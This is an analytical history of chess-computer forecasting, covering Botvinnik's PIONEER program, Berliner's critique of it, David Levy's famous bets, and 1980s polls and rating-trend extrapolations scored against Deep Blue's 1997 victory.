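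The program's best-known success was solving an endgame study by the Czechoslovak grandmaster Richard Réti. White has a king on h8 and a pawn on c6, and Black has a king on a6 and a pawn on h5. The white king seems too far away to catch the black pawn or support its own. White draws by moving the king diagonally to g7, f6 and e5. The king can reach h2 in six moves either straight down the edge of the board or by way of e5, which is three moves from both h8 and h2. The diagonal route therefore loses no time in the chase and brings the king close enough to support its own pawn. PIONEER was built to detect distances of this sort.

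On 28 January 1977 the program produced a tree of only 54 moves for such a study, and in his memoir Botvinnik called this "a remarkable event in cybernetics". But he also concluded that move search alone could not keep the tree small in an unfamiliar position. The program would also need libraries of stored experience and positional understanding, because paths and zones captured only part of what a master knows and the rest still had to be put into words.

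PIONEER never played a complete game in public. The organizers of the 1977 world computer championship in Toronto invited the team, but the program was not ready. In a newsgroup discussion, Vardi, d'Arcy and Collier quote an interview Botvinnik gave to the journal of the International Computer Chess Association (ICCA), apparently in the late 1980s. He said the design was complete, but mathematicians who didn't play chess had turned it into about 60,000 lines of code full of mistakes. The team also had only sixteen hours of computer time a week, on Sundays and at night. Computing a single tree took six or seven hours, so after fixing one bug they might wait a week to test the program again. Two of his four mathematicians had already left.

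Collier defended the approach by pointing out that nobody had tried it on the supercomputers and special chess machines that brute-force programs used. This was a reasonable objection, but Botvinnik seems to have had a chance to try a faster machine. According to Berliner, he turned down an offer for the 1989 world championship in Edmonton that included a computer a hundred times faster than his own and a paid trip two weeks early for himself and an assistant. On the figures in the interview, that computer would have cut each search to about four minutes, close to the time a player has for a move in a tournament. The program would still have had bugs, but it would have been fast enough to play.

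PIONEER's last two programmers, Reznitsky and Chudakoff (1990), reported that the program chose moves and followed lines as a highly rated player would, but was too slow for tournaments. In a passage from their article quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, they added that a search on a personal computer could take several hours and that the program failed to find the solution in some positions, especially endgames. The project ended in 1990.

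Parts of the work were useful elsewhere. Google Arts & Culture's *How AI is Shaping the Chess World* mentions that PIONEER helped to plan power station maintenance, the kind of practical problem Botvinnik had always hoped it would solve. A commercial chess computer from 1984 used his method of generating moves. Berliner called the 1970 book "magnificent" because it gave exact, programmable definitions of things strong players see at a glance, and said it had influenced several of his own programs, including Hitech.

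### Berliner's criticism

In his eighties, Botvinnik continued his work with a successor program, CC Sapiens. In 1993 he published its analysis of three positions in the ICCA's journal. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Mikhail Botvinnik* lists replies by Berliner and by Botvinnik's old rival Bronstein. Berliner was furious, and he knew enough about both chess and programming to check the work himself.

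His charge was "manicuring", meaning adjusting a program until it handles a few chosen examples beautifully but can do little else. He admitted doing this himself around 1969, when he wanted his program J. Biit to beat Mac Hack, which always played the same game under the same settings. He chose openings that suited J. Biit, and whenever it blundered he extended its stored opening moves past that point. J. Biit eventually won 1½ to ½, but the result was no evidence that it was the better program in general.

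Berliner found signs of the same thing in a tree for the Réti study that Botvinnik had published in 1984. In one branch, the black king moves illegally to a square attacked by a pawn, and White captures the king. In another, the king again moves illegally next to the pawn, but White does not capture it, and the program rates the position as equal. A program that applied one set of rules throughout should have treated the two cases alike. Berliner also thought the achievement was small, because the best brute-force programs of the time could solve the study in a few seconds.

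One of the positions from 1993 came from a game between Kasparov and the grandmaster Zoltán Ribli. The published analysis concluded that White had a certain draw and perhaps a win. But one of its lines stopped just before a queen check that would have won for Black, and the analysis left out an earlier check that Black would obviously want to try. A footnote attributed these mistakes to a programming error. Berliner didn't believe this explanation, because Botvinnik had praised the same analysis as the work of a master at the board.

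The Kasparov position is weaker evidence than Berliner made it seem. Berliner's own program, B* Hitech, analyzed it and found a win for White in about two minutes. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built Deep Thought, then told him of a much tougher defense, which Hsu had worked out with Kasparov and a later version of Deep Thought. The longest line ran to 31 plies. This exposed what Berliner called a serious bug in his program's search, and he got the full solution only after fixing it. A bug that shows up in a difficult position therefore doesn't prove manicuring. The inconsistent Réti tree and the absence of any published game are more damaging. Berliner noted that even Newell, Shaw and Simon had published their program's games, though it played poorly.

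Berliner also objected to the method, saying that a plan needs a search "to act as devil's advocate". In an endgame from the same article, the program stopped analyzing a line in which White was a pawn ahead and judged White to be lost. The judgment was right, but adding one black pawn on h7 would have made it wrong. Berliner estimated that a program would need twenty pages of instructions to tell the two cases apart by reasoning alone, while a search could do so by examining about twenty more positions. Chess contains thousands of such cases.

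Berliner had spent years on programs meant to play in the human style, including B* Hitech, so he was not an advocate of pure brute force. He also had a stake in the dispute, since he complained that research funders took Botvinnik seriously. But his rule that a program should prove itself by playing whole games was fair, and PIONEER never met it.

Botvinnik's forecast of the outcome was much more accurate than his forecast of the method. He said a machine would become a grandmaster, and in 1975 he was the only former champion to say so plainly. He lived to see Deep Thought beat Larsen, but died in May 1995, two years before Kasparov's defeat. He argued that a computer could do whatever a human master could do. That doesn't require the computer to do it in the same way, but he worked for more than thirty years on the belief that it would. The machines that passed the milestones of 1983, 1988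 and 1997 all relied on examining enormous numbers of positions. Anyone judging by PIONEER in 1988 would have concluded that an electronic grandmaster was still far away.

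## What did David Levy's bets show?

While Botvinnik was trying to build a master-level chess program, David Levy was betting that nobody would build one soon. Levy won the Scottish championship in 1968 and became an international master the following year. He also taught programming to undergraduates in Glasgow University's computer science department. His bets are therefore forecasts by an expert in both fields, although in 1968 he knew far more about chess than about chess programs.

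### The wager of 1968

In August 1968 Levy went to an annual workshop in Edinburgh held by Donald Michie, the head of the university's machine intelligence department. At a party one evening, Levy beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and leading AI researcher, in a friendly game of chess. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years.

The fullest account of what followed is the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), an interview from 2005. Levy thought McCarthy was talking nonsense and offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary of £895. Michie asked for half the bet. They shook hands on a deadline at the end of August 1978 and wrote nothing down.

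Seymour Papert joined about a year later. He offered to bet on five years instead of ten, but Levy told him that this would be unfair on him, so Papert put £250 on the original ten. In the early 1970s Edward Kozdrowicki, who had co-written the chess program COKO, added another £250. In about 1974 Michie telephoned to ask whether he could double his own share to £500, and offered a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program that Michie had helped to develop. Levy accepted both, and Michie's larger share brought the total to £1,250.

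Accounts of the prediction differ. Friedel (2017), in *Computer chess history*, writes that the researchers had predicted a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. Levy always wrote that they had predicted it would beat him, including in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), which he published with the computer scientist Monty Newborn. Levy's version is more reliable, because he was there and had no reason to understate his opponents' claim. The stakes are also easy to confuse, because Levy and Newborn value the original £500 at $1,250, and the final total was £1,250.

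It is less clear whether one lost game would have settled the bet. Levy lost a game to a program in 1978, and McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid him anyway, so they evidently took the bet to be about a whole match.

A machine that matched Levy would still have been several years from matching the world champion. Levy put his 1978 rating at about 2360 to 2370 on the international scale, or roughly 2510 on the American one, and Bobby Fischer's at retirement at 2780, a gap of between 270 and 420 points. If each doubling of speed added nearly 80 points and speed doubled every two years, a machine that had just caught up with Levy would need another seven to eleven years to catch Fischer. McCarthy's forecast therefore implied a machine champion in the second half of the 1980s, which was still too early but far more cautious than the 1967 date that Simon and Newell had predicted.

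### Why Levy was so sure

A few weeks before the party, Levy had easily beaten a program by Alan Kotok at a computing congress in Edinburgh. The win was weak evidence of how well the best programs played, since Kotok's dated from the early 1960s, before Mac Hack. Levy may also have given the game more importance in hindsight. When an interviewer asked him in 1979 about his first game against a program, he named a later opponent.

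His main reason was more general. He thought McCarthy had great faith in his own science and "just doesn't realize how difficult it is to play chess". Levy was well placed to judge how much the programs still had to improve, but he had much less evidence about how quickly they would do so.

Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints two predictions Levy made in 1973 that went well beyond his bet. He was tempted to speculate that no program would become an international master before 2000, and he thought the idea of a machine world champion belonged only in science fiction.

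Levy also made smaller bets of this kind. At a tournament in 1974, he told the programmers of Chaos that they could not make a computer play the rook and pawn against rook ending perfectly within a year. They bet him $100 that they could, and paid a year later, admitting that they had not even managed to start. Ken Thompson, who later built Belle, took part in the same tournament. In a recollection reprinted in Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy*, he quotes Levy as saying that computers could not play even simple endgames "and they never will".

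Thompson did some arithmetic and decided that the ending was solvable. It has only five pieces, including the two kings, so there are at most 64⁵, or about a billion, ways to place them on the board. A computer could work out the right result for every arrangement once, store the results in a table and look them up. Levy objected that winning took too many plies. Thompson answered that the number of plies didn't matter, because a program with the table would not have to search.

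Levy was not convinced, and in 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, of the Soviet program Kaissa, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka. About a year later he learned that he had lost. The programs of 1974 couldn't search deeply enough to play the ending, as he had thought, but he had wrongly assumed that searching was the only way to play it.

### The match in Toronto

The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying that nobody had a program worth a formal challenge until 1977, late in the ten-year period. He had a warning in the mid-1970s, when he played a large group of programs at once. He beat most of them, but after midnight he was still behind in two games, against Chess 4.4 and Treefrog, and their programmers agreed to draws. An article in Creative Computing (1977) concluded that Levy's ten-year bet "may still be safe" in a head-to-head match.

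Levy prepared for programs as he would for people. He had noticed that in the Sicilian Defence, his favorite opening, the Northwestern University program tended to exchange a pair of knights because this left Black with an isolated pawn. An isolated pawn is usually a weakness, but in this position it hardly matters, and Black gets more pawns in the center in return. Against Chess 4.5 in Pittsburgh in April 1977, Levy made an inferior early move so that the program could no longer follow its stored openings. It exchanged the knights, as he had expected, and he won.

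The decisive match began in Toronto on 26 August 1978, a few days before the deadline. Levy played Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin that ran on a Control Data computer in Minnesota. He planned to check each move for short tactical tricks, up to about seven moves long, and otherwise to aim for advantages too far ahead for any search to reach. He called this "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully" in a chess column that November (Levy, 1978).

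Levy's strategy of doing nothing nearly failed in the first game. He underestimated a knight sacrifice and ended up three pawns down in the endgame, but the program failed to convert its advantage and he drew. He won the next two games comfortably. He then needed only half a point from the remaining three to tie the match and keep his money, so he decided to test the program at its own strength. In game four he chose a sharp, unsound opening, tried to out-calculate the machine, and lost. He went back to doing nothing in game five and won. Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* gives the final score as 3½–1½, with the sixth game unplayed.

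Levy's score of 70 per cent in the match corresponds to a rating advantage of about 150 points. If the fourth game is left out as an experiment, he scored 3½ out of 4, which corresponds to about 340. Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, later put Chess 4.7 at around 1850 on the American scale, some 660 points below his estimate of his own rating. An opponent that much weaker should score about a tenth of a point in five games, and the program scored one and a half. Five games are too few for an exact figure, but 1850 looks too low. Right after the match, Levy had called it far more difficult than he had dreamed possible in 1968.

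McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly. Kozdrowicki did not, and Levy said so in the newsletter of the International Computer Chess Association.

### McCarthy's letter

McCarthy sent a letter with his check. By Levy's account, McCarthy wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force.

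Levy was paraphrasing the letter twenty-seven years later, but his paraphrase is consistent with what McCarthy was writing at the time. In a letter to a magazine editor, McCarthy (1979) suggested limiting how much computing a program may do for each move, and wrote that AI would benefit from being able to compare "how clever a program is apart from how fast it is". *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), a newsgroup post about a dinner with McCarthy, reports the same dissatisfaction.

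In a May 1989 lecture, *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989), McCarthy illustrated the complaint with an endgame from Berliner's doctoral thesis, in which White wins by walking his king around a wall of pawns to capture one of them. Several programs found the win by brute force in three to twenty seconds. McCarthy argued that a person simply sees that the black king has to stay near a dangerous white pawn, so it can't stop the white king's walk, and the exact black moves don't matter. Starting the white king further away would lengthen the win from ten moves to fourteen without making the problem any harder for a person.

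This is a good description of something the programs lacked, but it does not justify the forecast. Brute-force programs were the strongest in 1978, and even they could not beat Levy. A program of the kind McCarthy had in mind would have done worse. Botvinnik had been working on the intelligent approach for twenty years and had no program that could play a game, although more people working on it might have done better. Like Simon and Newell, McCarthy got the date wrong partly because he was wrong about the method. He was still somewhat early in the same 1989 lecture, where he said that the best program "may beat the World Champion in 1992".

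### How Levy changed his mind

Levy traced his first doubts to the world computer championship in Stockholm in 1974, a year after the remark about science fiction. While commenting on a game for the audience, he said he would be very surprised if one of the American programs gave up a piece for a lasting positional advantage, and the program then did so. Programs normally sacrificed pieces only when their search found a concrete gain, and Levy called this the first really significant jump he had seen.

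By November 1978 he had changed his mind. He told readers of his column that "within a decade or two" the world champion might well be a computer program. In a 1979 interview with *Omni* magazine he was firmer about the outcome, though he gave no date. He said he would have answered "Nonsense" ten years earlier but was now "absolutely sure" that a computer would be a terrifyingly good champion.

His reasoning had also changed. In 1968 he had based his argument on the difficulty of chess. In 1979 he thought chess was as subtle as ever, and he explained at length why programs were bad at strategy, but he expected them to beat the best players through sheer computing power. Like McCarthy, he regretted this and would have preferred a champion program that examined a few moves intelligently.

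Levy was much too optimistic about hardware, expecting computers to become a hundred thousand or even a million times faster within a decade. According to Friedel's notes to a game from February 1979, Chess 4.8 examined 713,868 positions in 245 seconds, or about 2,900 a second. Ten years later, Michie credited the top machines with over 700,000 a second. That is about 240 times as many, or nearly eight doublings, which should have been worth about 600 rating points. Adding 600 to a rating of 1850 to 2000 for the Northwestern program gives 2450 to 2600, and Deep Thought's American rating in 1990 was 2552. Levy was therefore right that faster hardware would make the machines stronger, but if computers had become a hundred thousand times faster, a machine should have passed Kasparov well before 1989.

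### From five more years to none

Soon after Toronto, Dan McCracken, a well-known author of programming textbooks, remarked to Levy that he surely wouldn't bet again. Levy answered that he would bet on another five years, and they agreed on $1,000. According to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Levy had turned down a ten-year renewal because of the progress he had seen.

In a televised game in Hamburg in February 1979, Levy chose a wild opening, sacrificed a rook and overlooked a queen move that left him, in his own words, "hopelessly lost". He escaped with a draw. Like the fourth game in Toronto, this game suggests that Levy's margin over the machines depended heavily on how he chose to play.

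In 1984, at the end of the five years, Levy won the $1,000 by beating Cray Blitz, the reigning world computer champion, 4–0. He had trained seriously with Danny Kopec, another international master. The score overstates his advantage, because the program lost two of the games due to hardware failures, but Robert Hyatt, one of its programmers, doubted that it could have won the match even without them.

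Levy could see Belle and other machines improving, so this time he offered $1,000 to the first team to beat him in a match, without setting a new deadline. *Omni* added $4,000. In November 1984 he also predicted that a program would win a tournament game against a grandmaster by the twentieth anniversary of the magazine *Creative Computing*, ten years away. Deep Thought did that four years later. By 1986 he was writing about when brute-force programs would beat Kasparov.

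Michie arranged Levy's last match, against Deep Thought, for December 1989 in London. A year before, a column in The Spectator (1988) doubted that Levy could still beat the top computer. Michie was more hopeful. *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) quotes his view that the machines might still be vulnerable to Levy's style. He pointed to Dominic Lawson, a former county player, who had put Deep Thought in serious danger in a 30-minute game after about an hour's briefing from Levy. Lawson ran short of time and lost.

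Levy lost all four games. He told the Computer History Museum that he had predicted exactly this score, though he said this sixteen years later. If he did, his forecast was much better than the bookmakers'. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*, Peter Jansen, who operated Deep Thought, reported within days of the match that the odds beforehand had strongly favored Levy. Levy had not played seriously for more than ten years, but he believed Deep Thought was stronger than he had ever been.

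### What the bets tested

Because Levy finally lost a match, the forecasts on both sides can be scored.

| Made in | Forecast | Event | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | McCarthy and Michie: a program beats Levy by 1978 | 1989 | −11 |
| about 1969 | Papert: a program beats Levy within five years | 1989 | about −15 |
| 1968 | Levy: no program beats him by 1978 | 1989 | 0 |
| 1973 | Levy: no international master before 2000 | about 1990 | about +10 |
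| 1973 | Levy: a machine champion is science fiction | 1997 | "never" |
| 1978 | Levy: perhaps a machine champion within a decade or two | 1997 | 0 |
| 1979 | Levy: no program beats him in the next five years | 1989 | 0 |
| 1984 | Levy: a program beats a grandmaster by 1994 | 1988 | 0 |
| 1989 | McCarthy: perhaps a machine champion in 1992 | 1997 | −5 |

The date for international master strength is based on Deep Thought's American rating of 2552. Levy put the American scale about 150 points above the international one, which would make the machine's international rating almost exactly 2400. If Levy meant the official title rather than the strength, his prediction would be harder to fault but also much less interesting.

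Levy's win in the famous bet showed that his opponents were wrong, but it did not confirm his own view of machines. The threshold was safe, at least in hindsight, and he would have won whether he expected a program to beat him in 1980, in 1990 or never. Judging by the 1973 remarks, his expectation was about as far wrong as McCarthy's, in the opposite direction.

The four AI researchers' losing bets also count as one result, because they were not independent. Levy recruited Papert and Kozdrowicki because they were so sure he would lose, and a scientist who thought ten years was too short for a computer to beat him had no reason to bet against him.

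Levy was also not a typical international master, because he had studied the programs' habits. A blurb in the electronics magazine Elektor joked that as a former programmer he had an "unfair advantage". A machine might have beaten other players of his rating somewhat sooner. But the bet may have sped up progress in computer chess. Levy thought the publicity had made people want to write the program that would beat him, and his dismissal of computer endgames annoyed Thompson into working on them for about ten years.

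Levy's behavior after winning is better evidence of skill. Someone who had merely been lucky, or who still held his 1973 views in 1978, would have been happy to bet on another ten years. Levy offered to bet on only five, and when those ended he offered no further bet. A ten-year renewal at the end of the Toronto match would have expired in September 1988, two months before Deep Thought beat Larsen and fifteen months before it beat Levy.

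## How close did the polls and trend lines of the 1980s come?

Levy bet on whether a program could beat him. During the 1980s, more people predicted when a program would beat the world champion. Some gave an opinion when asked at a tournament, and others extrapolated from past ratings or computing speeds.

### Opinions from Los Angeles

At a North American computer chess championship early in the decade, Newborn said a program could become world champion within five years. Mike Valvo, the tournament director and an international master, predicted ten years. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the microcomputer program Sargon, predicted fifteen, and Ken Thompson more than twenty. A few people thought it would never happen, but the most common answer was around 2000.

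These forecasts are usually dated 1982, but they were probably made in 1981. A magazine printed them in January 1982, and that year's championship was not held until October, according to the date on Newborn's photograph *Game room at 13th ACM North American Computer Chess Championship* (1982). Valvo directed the previous championship, in Los Angeles in November 1981, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Counting from 1981, Newborn's forecast was eleven years too early, Valvo's six and the Spracklens' one. Thompson's was at least four years too late, and the most common answer was three years too late.

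Everyone named here except Valvo wrote chess programs, and the programmers' answers ranged from five years to more than twenty, so the answers did not divide by profession. Thompson, the most cautious of the programmers, had built Belle, one of the strongest machines of the time. The surviving record of his forecast doesn't include his reasons, but he had some grounds for caution, since Belle's gain from each extra ply had shrunk as it searched deeper.

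Some programmers also thought that hardware would soon reach its limits. *Limitations of brute-force programs* (jim, 1981), a newsgroup post from that December by the programmer of TECH, put his program's theoretical limit at about 13 plies. Reaching that depth would take some 400,000 parallel processors, and the time signals need to travel between them would limit the gain from adding more. He thought his limit was probably similar to Thompson's figure of 11 plies. Deep Thought was averaging about ten plies by early 1989. If each extra ply takes six times the work, Deep Blue's speed in 1997 was enough for about three more, so it searched to roughly the depth he had considered the limit.

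The Spracklens came closest. They attributed about 90 per cent of the recent improvement in programs to faster evaluation and only 10 per cent to better evaluation. Someone who believes this can forecast chess strength from computer speed, which is much easier to predict. However, one good forecast out of five is weak evidence that the method works.

A panel at the 1984 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) still couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum. At a computer chess workshop in 1988, the most heated remarks were about whether and when machines would compare with the best humans. That discussion also ended without a consensus, though a report of it mentions a sense of inevitability.

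### Berliner's short forecasts

Deep Thought's win over Larsen in November 1988 encouraged Hans Berliner to predict that a machine would soon be stronger than Kasparov. Michael Rocks's *'Deep Thought' in chess*, a newspaper column from February 1989, reports that Berliner expected this within three years. A month later, Keene reported the forecast as within four years. Berliner may have made two forecasts, or one of the columnists may have misreported him. The three-year forecast was about six years too early, and the four-year forecast was about four years too early.

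Berliner led Hitech, a competitor to Deep Thought at the same university, although Rocks also wrote that he was in charge of Deep Thought. Hsu and colleagues state that faculty members working on computer chess had no connection with their team, so Berliner was not advertising his own machine. As a former world correspondence chess champion, he also knew how much better Kasparov was than the grandmasters Deep Thought could beat, but still expected the gap to close very quickly.

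Jim Adams of the ACM made a similar forecast. COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) quotes him as expecting a computer world champion within four years. The magazine printed this just after reporting that Kasparov had beaten Deep Thought. Adams was about three years too early.

### The Edmonton poll

The best sample of opinion comes from the world computer chess championship in Edmonton, Canada, in the spring of 1989, where 43 computer scientists and strong chess players predicted when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Levy and Newborn published the answers in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*, and Jay Whitley summarized them in a newsgroup discussion, Phelps and Whitley (1993), *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* The mean of the answers that gave a year was 2005, and Whitley judged the median to be about 2000.

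A few very late answers can pull the mean above the median. Changing one of about 42 answers from 2000 to 2100 would raise the mean by more than two years without changing the median. The median is therefore the better summary, and the median forecast was three years too late.

The meaning of the poll question is in some doubt. In 1993 a reader asked Whitley whether "defeat" referred to a game or a match. Whitley thought the book was discussing when a machine would be demonstrably superior to the champion, with a higher rating. Robert Hyatt of Cray Blitz said he had understood it as a match for the title, if such a match were possible. The 1997 match is the right test on Hyatt's reading. If the test is when machine ratings passed all human ratings, in 2005 or 2006, the mean forecast was almost exactly right and the median was five or six years too early. Hyatt's reading fits the wording better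 and comes from someone who answered the poll.

Whitley gave five of the answers by name. The table puts them alongside the other opinions, with errors measured from 1997.

| Made in | Forecaster | Background | Forecast | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Newborn | Computer scientist | By 1986 | −11 |
| 1981 | Valvo | International master | 1991 | −6 |
| 1981 | The Spracklens | Chess programmers | 1996 | −1 |
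| 1981 | Thompson | Chess programmer | After 2001 | at least +4 |
| 1988–89 | Berliner | Dual expert | By 1991 or 1993 | −6 or −4 |
| 1989 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | Chess programmer | 1994 | −3 |
| 1989 | Larry Kaufman | Dual expert | 1995 | −2 |
| 1989 | Hyatt | Chess programmer | 2000 | +3 |
| 1989 | Levy | Dual expert | 2014 | +17 |
| 1989 | David Cahlander | Computer engineer | Never | "never" |
| 1990 | Adams | Computing association | By 1994 | −3 |
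| 1993 | Hyatt | Chess programmer | 2010–2020 | +13 |

Kaufman counts as a dual expert because he had been an international master since 1980 and had worked on chess programs since about 1986. None of the five was purely a chess player, so their answers don't show whether the masters in Edmonton were more sceptical than the programmers. But the flat "never" came from someone in computing, and the latest date came from Levy, who knew both fields. The three dual experts in the table gave dates that spanned more than twenty years.

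The poll also overrepresents people interested in machines. Twenty-four teams from nine countries took part in the championship, and the Chessprogramming wiki lists Levy, Valvo and Danny Kopec among the commentators. Masters who thought computer chess was a waste of time had little reason to attend, so masters in general might well have given later dates.

The most common forecast in 1981 was about 2000, and the median in 1989 was still about 2000. In between, Belle reached master strength and Deep Thought beat a grandmaster. If those results had come much sooner or later than people expected, the forecast date should have shifted in the same direction. The comparison is rough because the groups were different, but it suggests that people who followed the field had a fair idea of the pace by 1981. By then, Simon and Newell's optimism of 1957 had largely disappeared.

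### Why Hyatt moved his date back

By March 1993, Hyatt thought that 2010 to 2020 "might be the decade". Even the start of that range was thirteen years too late, a larger error than in his 1989 forecast, which was three years too late.

Hyatt's main reason was a problem that had puzzled him for a couple of years. A passed pawn has no enemy pawns in its way or on the neighboring files, so it may be able to advance and become a queen. If it is also isolated, no friendly pawn can defend it. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game and sometimes becomes a fatal weakness, depending on how quickly each side can bring its pieces to it. Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program couldn't search far enough ahead to create the pawn, rearrange all the pieces and find the outcome. In a tournament game two weeks earlier, the program had readily created one from a solid position, its pieces had become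 tied up defending the pawn, and it was lucky to draw.

He had also seen a program keep a rook on the seventh rank because its rules gave a large bonus for a rook there. The bonus normally makes sense because the rook attacks the opponent's pawns. In this game the rank had no pawns, and the program needed the rook elsewhere.

Hyatt concluded that general rules would get programs past masters and perhaps international masters, but not past Kasparov. He thought programs already searched deeply enough but lacked knowledge. He conceded that if Deep Blue could reach 14 plies, which he doubted, its tactics would become "nearly overwhelming".

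Hyatt was partly right about knowledge. IBM brought in the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to improve Deep Blue's judgment of positions before the 1997 match, according to UCSC's *Deep Blue Inspires Deep Thinking About Artificial Intelligence By Computer Scientist*. But Hyatt's examples prove only that programs had serious weaknesses in 1993, not how long these would take to fix or whether a machine had to fix them before it could win. In 1968, Levy had also inferred how long programs would need from how hard chess was.

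### Levy's straight line

Levy had tried a more mechanical method in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986), an article for the ICCA's journal. He collected the major results of programs against people and gave each a performance rating, the rating at which a player would be expected to get that result. He plotted the ratings by year, fitted a straight line, and extended it to the world champion's level.

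Chess programs' ratings would rise in a straight line if computers doubled in speed at regular intervals and each doubling added the same number of rating points. Two machines are enough for a rough projection. Between Mac Hack in 1966 and Belle in 1983, the best programs gained about 700 points, or 41 a year. Kasparov's record rating was about 2900 on the American scale, another 700 points above Belle. At the same pace, a machine would match it after another 17 years, in 2000, which was also the Edmonton median.

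Accounts differ on when Levy predicted a computer would match the world champion. Whitley wrote in 1993 that Levy's trend line, based on ratings from 1967 to 1985, reached the champion's rating in 1994. In a 2005 interview with the Computer History Museum, Levy said he had predicted 1997 and called his prediction "spot on".

Whitley's version is better evidence because he was reporting from the book four years before the match, when the result could not have influenced him. Levy was remembering a calculation from nineteen years earlier, and by then everyone associated 1997 with Kasparov's defeat. Levy may also have got both dates by using different rating scales, since his 150-point difference between American and international ratings equals three and a half years of progress at 41 points a year. This is only a guess, so −3 is the safer score for the line.

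Even if Levy's line gave 1994, that was a good forecast to make eleven years before the match. It was as close as the Edmonton median, though the people polled there had three more years of results to go on. It was also far closer than Levy's own answer in Edmonton, which was 2014.

Levy may have given a clue to the reason in the same interview, when he explained why he hadn't expected Deep Blue to improve enough between its 1996 and 1997 matches. He said he had been "conditioned" by years of people predicting progress faster than it came, and he had won a good deal of money from them. That experience justified his distrust of McCarthy's optimism, but it was a poor reason to distrust a line drawn through actual results.

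Hyatt's 1993 forecast also fits the trend poorly. He estimated Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 points above the best machines. At 41 points a year, the machines would close that gap in five to seven years, between 1998 and 2000. For the gap to last until 2010 or 2020, progress had to slow to between 7 and 18 points a year. Hyatt had a reason to expect a slowdown, since he thought more speed would no longer help much, but his forecast required the pace to fall by more than half almost immediately.

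Some other newsgroup readers made a similar mistake. Don Wedding guessed that a machine would beat the champion in a single game in 1996 and in a match in 2020. Paul Rubin also chose 1996 for the game, but "never" for the match, because he thought a champion who had lost a game would refuse to play a match. Both were right about the game, but a machine won a match only fifteen months later. Deep Blue had performed about 125 rating points below Kasparov in 1996, a gap that machines would normally have closed in about three years, so Wedding's 24 years was far too long. Rubin's argument was more reasonable because it depended on the champion's willingness to play.

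Another participant, Steven Edwards, bet on the trend in 1985, wagering $50 that a program would reach 2400 on the American scale by the end of 1990. Hitech did so about a year before the deadline. He then went double or nothing on a machine reaching world champion level by the end of 1995, either by its rating or by winning a match. If the match is the test, his deadline was two years too early.

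### The Deep Thought team's calculation

The builders of Deep Thought made the most detailed extrapolation. In their 1990 article, Hsu and colleagues forecast the strength of a successor that they expected to play its first game in 1992. Hsu was designing a chip to search at least three million positions a second, and the team planned to combine a thousand of these chips in a machine they expected to be at least 1,000 times as fast as Deep Thought.

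An extra ply multiplies the work by six, so the number of extra plies is the number of sixes one must multiply together to get 1,000:

log(1,000) / log(6) = 3.9 plies

Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second, and the team had in mind a machine that would search a billion, about 1,330 times as many. That speedup would add 4.0 plies, which at 200 points per ply is worth 800 points, the figure in the article. Deep Thought's results put it a little above 2600, so the new machine would play at about 3400.

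This rating was 500 points above Kasparov's record on the American scale. The Elo formula gives a machine with that lead an expected score of 5.7 points in a six-game match. Kasparov would draw about one game in every nine or ten and lose the rest.

The team's written forecast was more cautious than this. They thought that speed alone would let the machine "mount a serious challenge" to the champion, and that a long list of other improvements would let it win, "perhaps as soon as 1992". If they had fully believed in a rating of 3400, they would not have thought the other improvements were necessary. Hsu had also answered 1994 in Edmonton the year before, so 1992 was probably the earliest date the team thought possible. Kasparov disagreed. Taken at face value, the 1992 date was five years too early.

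The new design needed a thousand processors, and there was already some evidence that the extra speed would be hard to get. In October 1989 Kasparov easily won both games against the team's experimental six-processor version, which could search more than two million positions a second. The team called its play "rather disappointing". By February 1990, defects in the experimental software had forced the team back to two processors for a game against Anatoly Karpov, the former champion.

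### Redoing it with Deep Blue's speed

Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second in 1997, according to UCSC. That was 267 times as fast as Deep Thought but a fifth of the speed planned for 1992. The team's method converts that speedup into 3.1 extra plies and 620 extra rating points, for a rating of about 3220. A machine with that rating should have scored 5.2 points out of six against a 2900 player, but Deep Blue scored 3½.

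Extra speed was therefore probably worth less than the team assumed. Another calculation from around 1990, printed in *Speculation* (Robinson, 1995), used a more cautious figure of about 40 points per doubling of speed for ratings above 2500, based on an interpretation of Thompson's experiments. The team's 200 points per ply are equivalent to 77 per doubling.

Deep Blue was about eight doublings faster than Deep Thought. At 40 points per doubling, that adds about 320 points to 2600, which gives 2920. The table compares the two assumptions at both speeds, using the American scale and a rating of 2900 for Kasparov.

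| Positions per second | Value of speed | Machine's rating | Expected score in six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (planned for 1992) | 200 points per ply | 3400 | 5.7 |
| 200 million (actual, 1997) | 200 points per ply | 3220 | 5.2 |
| 1 billion (planned for 1992) | 40 points per doubling | 3015 | 4.0 |
| 200 million (actual, 1997) | 40 points per doubling | 2920 | 3.2 |
| Deep Blue's result in 1997 | | about 2960 | 3.5 |

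The result fits 40 points per doubling much better than 200 per ply. A rating based on six games has a margin of error of more than 100 points either way, and converting between the scales adds further doubt. With Levy's 150-point difference, Deep Blue's performance comes out at about 3010. But 3220 would still be too high, and other judgments of the machine support this. Even Levy, reviewing the predictions after the match (Levy, 1997), placed it among the world's top four players, not far above them all.

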